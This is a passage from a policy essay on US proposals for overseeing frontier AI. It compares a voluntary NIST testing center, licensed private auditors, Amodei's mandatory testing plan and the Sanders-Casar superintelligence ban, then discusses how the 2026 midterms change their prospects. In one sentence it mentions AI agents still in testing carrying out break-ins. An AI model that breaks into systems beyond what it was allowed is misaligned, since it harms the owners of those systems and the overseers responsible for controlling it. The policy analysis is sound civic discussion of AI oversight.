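| Design | Who would check | Could a developer refuse? | After a bad result |
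|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary center (Obernolte's June bill) | The center at NIST | Yes | The center can warn the developer and other agencies |
| Licensed evaluators (Obernolte-Trahan draft) | Private auditors licensed by the center | No, if it is large | The duty to fix problems is unclear |
| Mandatory testing (Amodei) | Outside testers and evaluators inside AI companies | No | The government could block risky training |
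| Ban (Sanders and Casar) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | No | Banned systems would be illegal to build |

A voluntary center is the only design with proven support in both parties, and it would build expertise that the other three designs need. Bullock argues that the government should start building this expertise before a crisis, because it can't do so in a few months. A voluntary center works as long as companies want to cooperate, but the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse. It also gives officials no lawful way to respond to a dangerous model, which is why the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June.

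Licensed evaluators could grow faster than a government agency because private firms can pay higher salaries and specialize in different risks. The objection is that developers would pay the people who judge them. Bullock expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities.

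Federal licensing should reduce this problem, since the center could set minimum requirements and revoke a bad auditor's license. Under the draft, the center could fine a developer for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but a developer that did both might still be free to ignore the auditor's advice.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

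This proposal fits the events of 2026 better than a review shortly before release, because an evaluator inside the company might have noticed the break-ins that agents still in testing carried out that summer.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The objection has some force because Anthropic can afford inspectors more easily than a new competitor can, but a law limited to frontier developers would spare almost every startup. A more serious difficulty is that officials would have to decide whether a training run is dangerous before anyone can test the finished model. Without clear criteria and a quick appeal, they could block valuable research on a guess.

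Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a new department. The argument for a ban is that if nobody could control such a system, testing it after completion would be too late and a fine would be useless. This argument holds even if disaster is uncertain, as long as the risk is too large to accept.

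Deciding what to ban is difficult. In November, *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists. A ban in one country could also leave the technology to rival countries unless other governments agreed to the same limits and could verify them. Casar's priorities for the next Congress now include a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That is easier to define than superintelligence, but AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much AI involvement to allow.

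Congress could combine parts of these designs by giving the center a statute now, letting licensed auditors do routine checks and reserving the power to block training for the most dangerous cases. It would then have to rewrite the confidentiality clause in Obernolte's June bill, or the regulator might not be able to use the center's best evidence.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

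Voters did not clearly ask for a particular AI policy. Candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills blamed on data centers. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favored safety rules did well, which may make members of Congress less afraid to oppose the industry.

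Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Trump can still veto it, however, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats can now refuse preemption unless it comes with federal duties. Both sides therefore have a reason to return to the kind of trade that Obernolte and Trahan tried to make.

The center's bill should be easier to pass. Every Democrat who voted on it in committee supported it, though its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it lapses in January. The new majority will also write the spending bills, which still need Trump's signature. But a president is less likely to veto a whole agency's budget over $20 million for AI testing than to veto a bill creating a new regulator.

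Congress can investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena the testing framework that the White House has refused to release and ask the center for its unpublished results on American models. The administration can resist in court, as it has against the nonprofit that sued for the framework, but it will find it harder to ignore the committees that set its budget.
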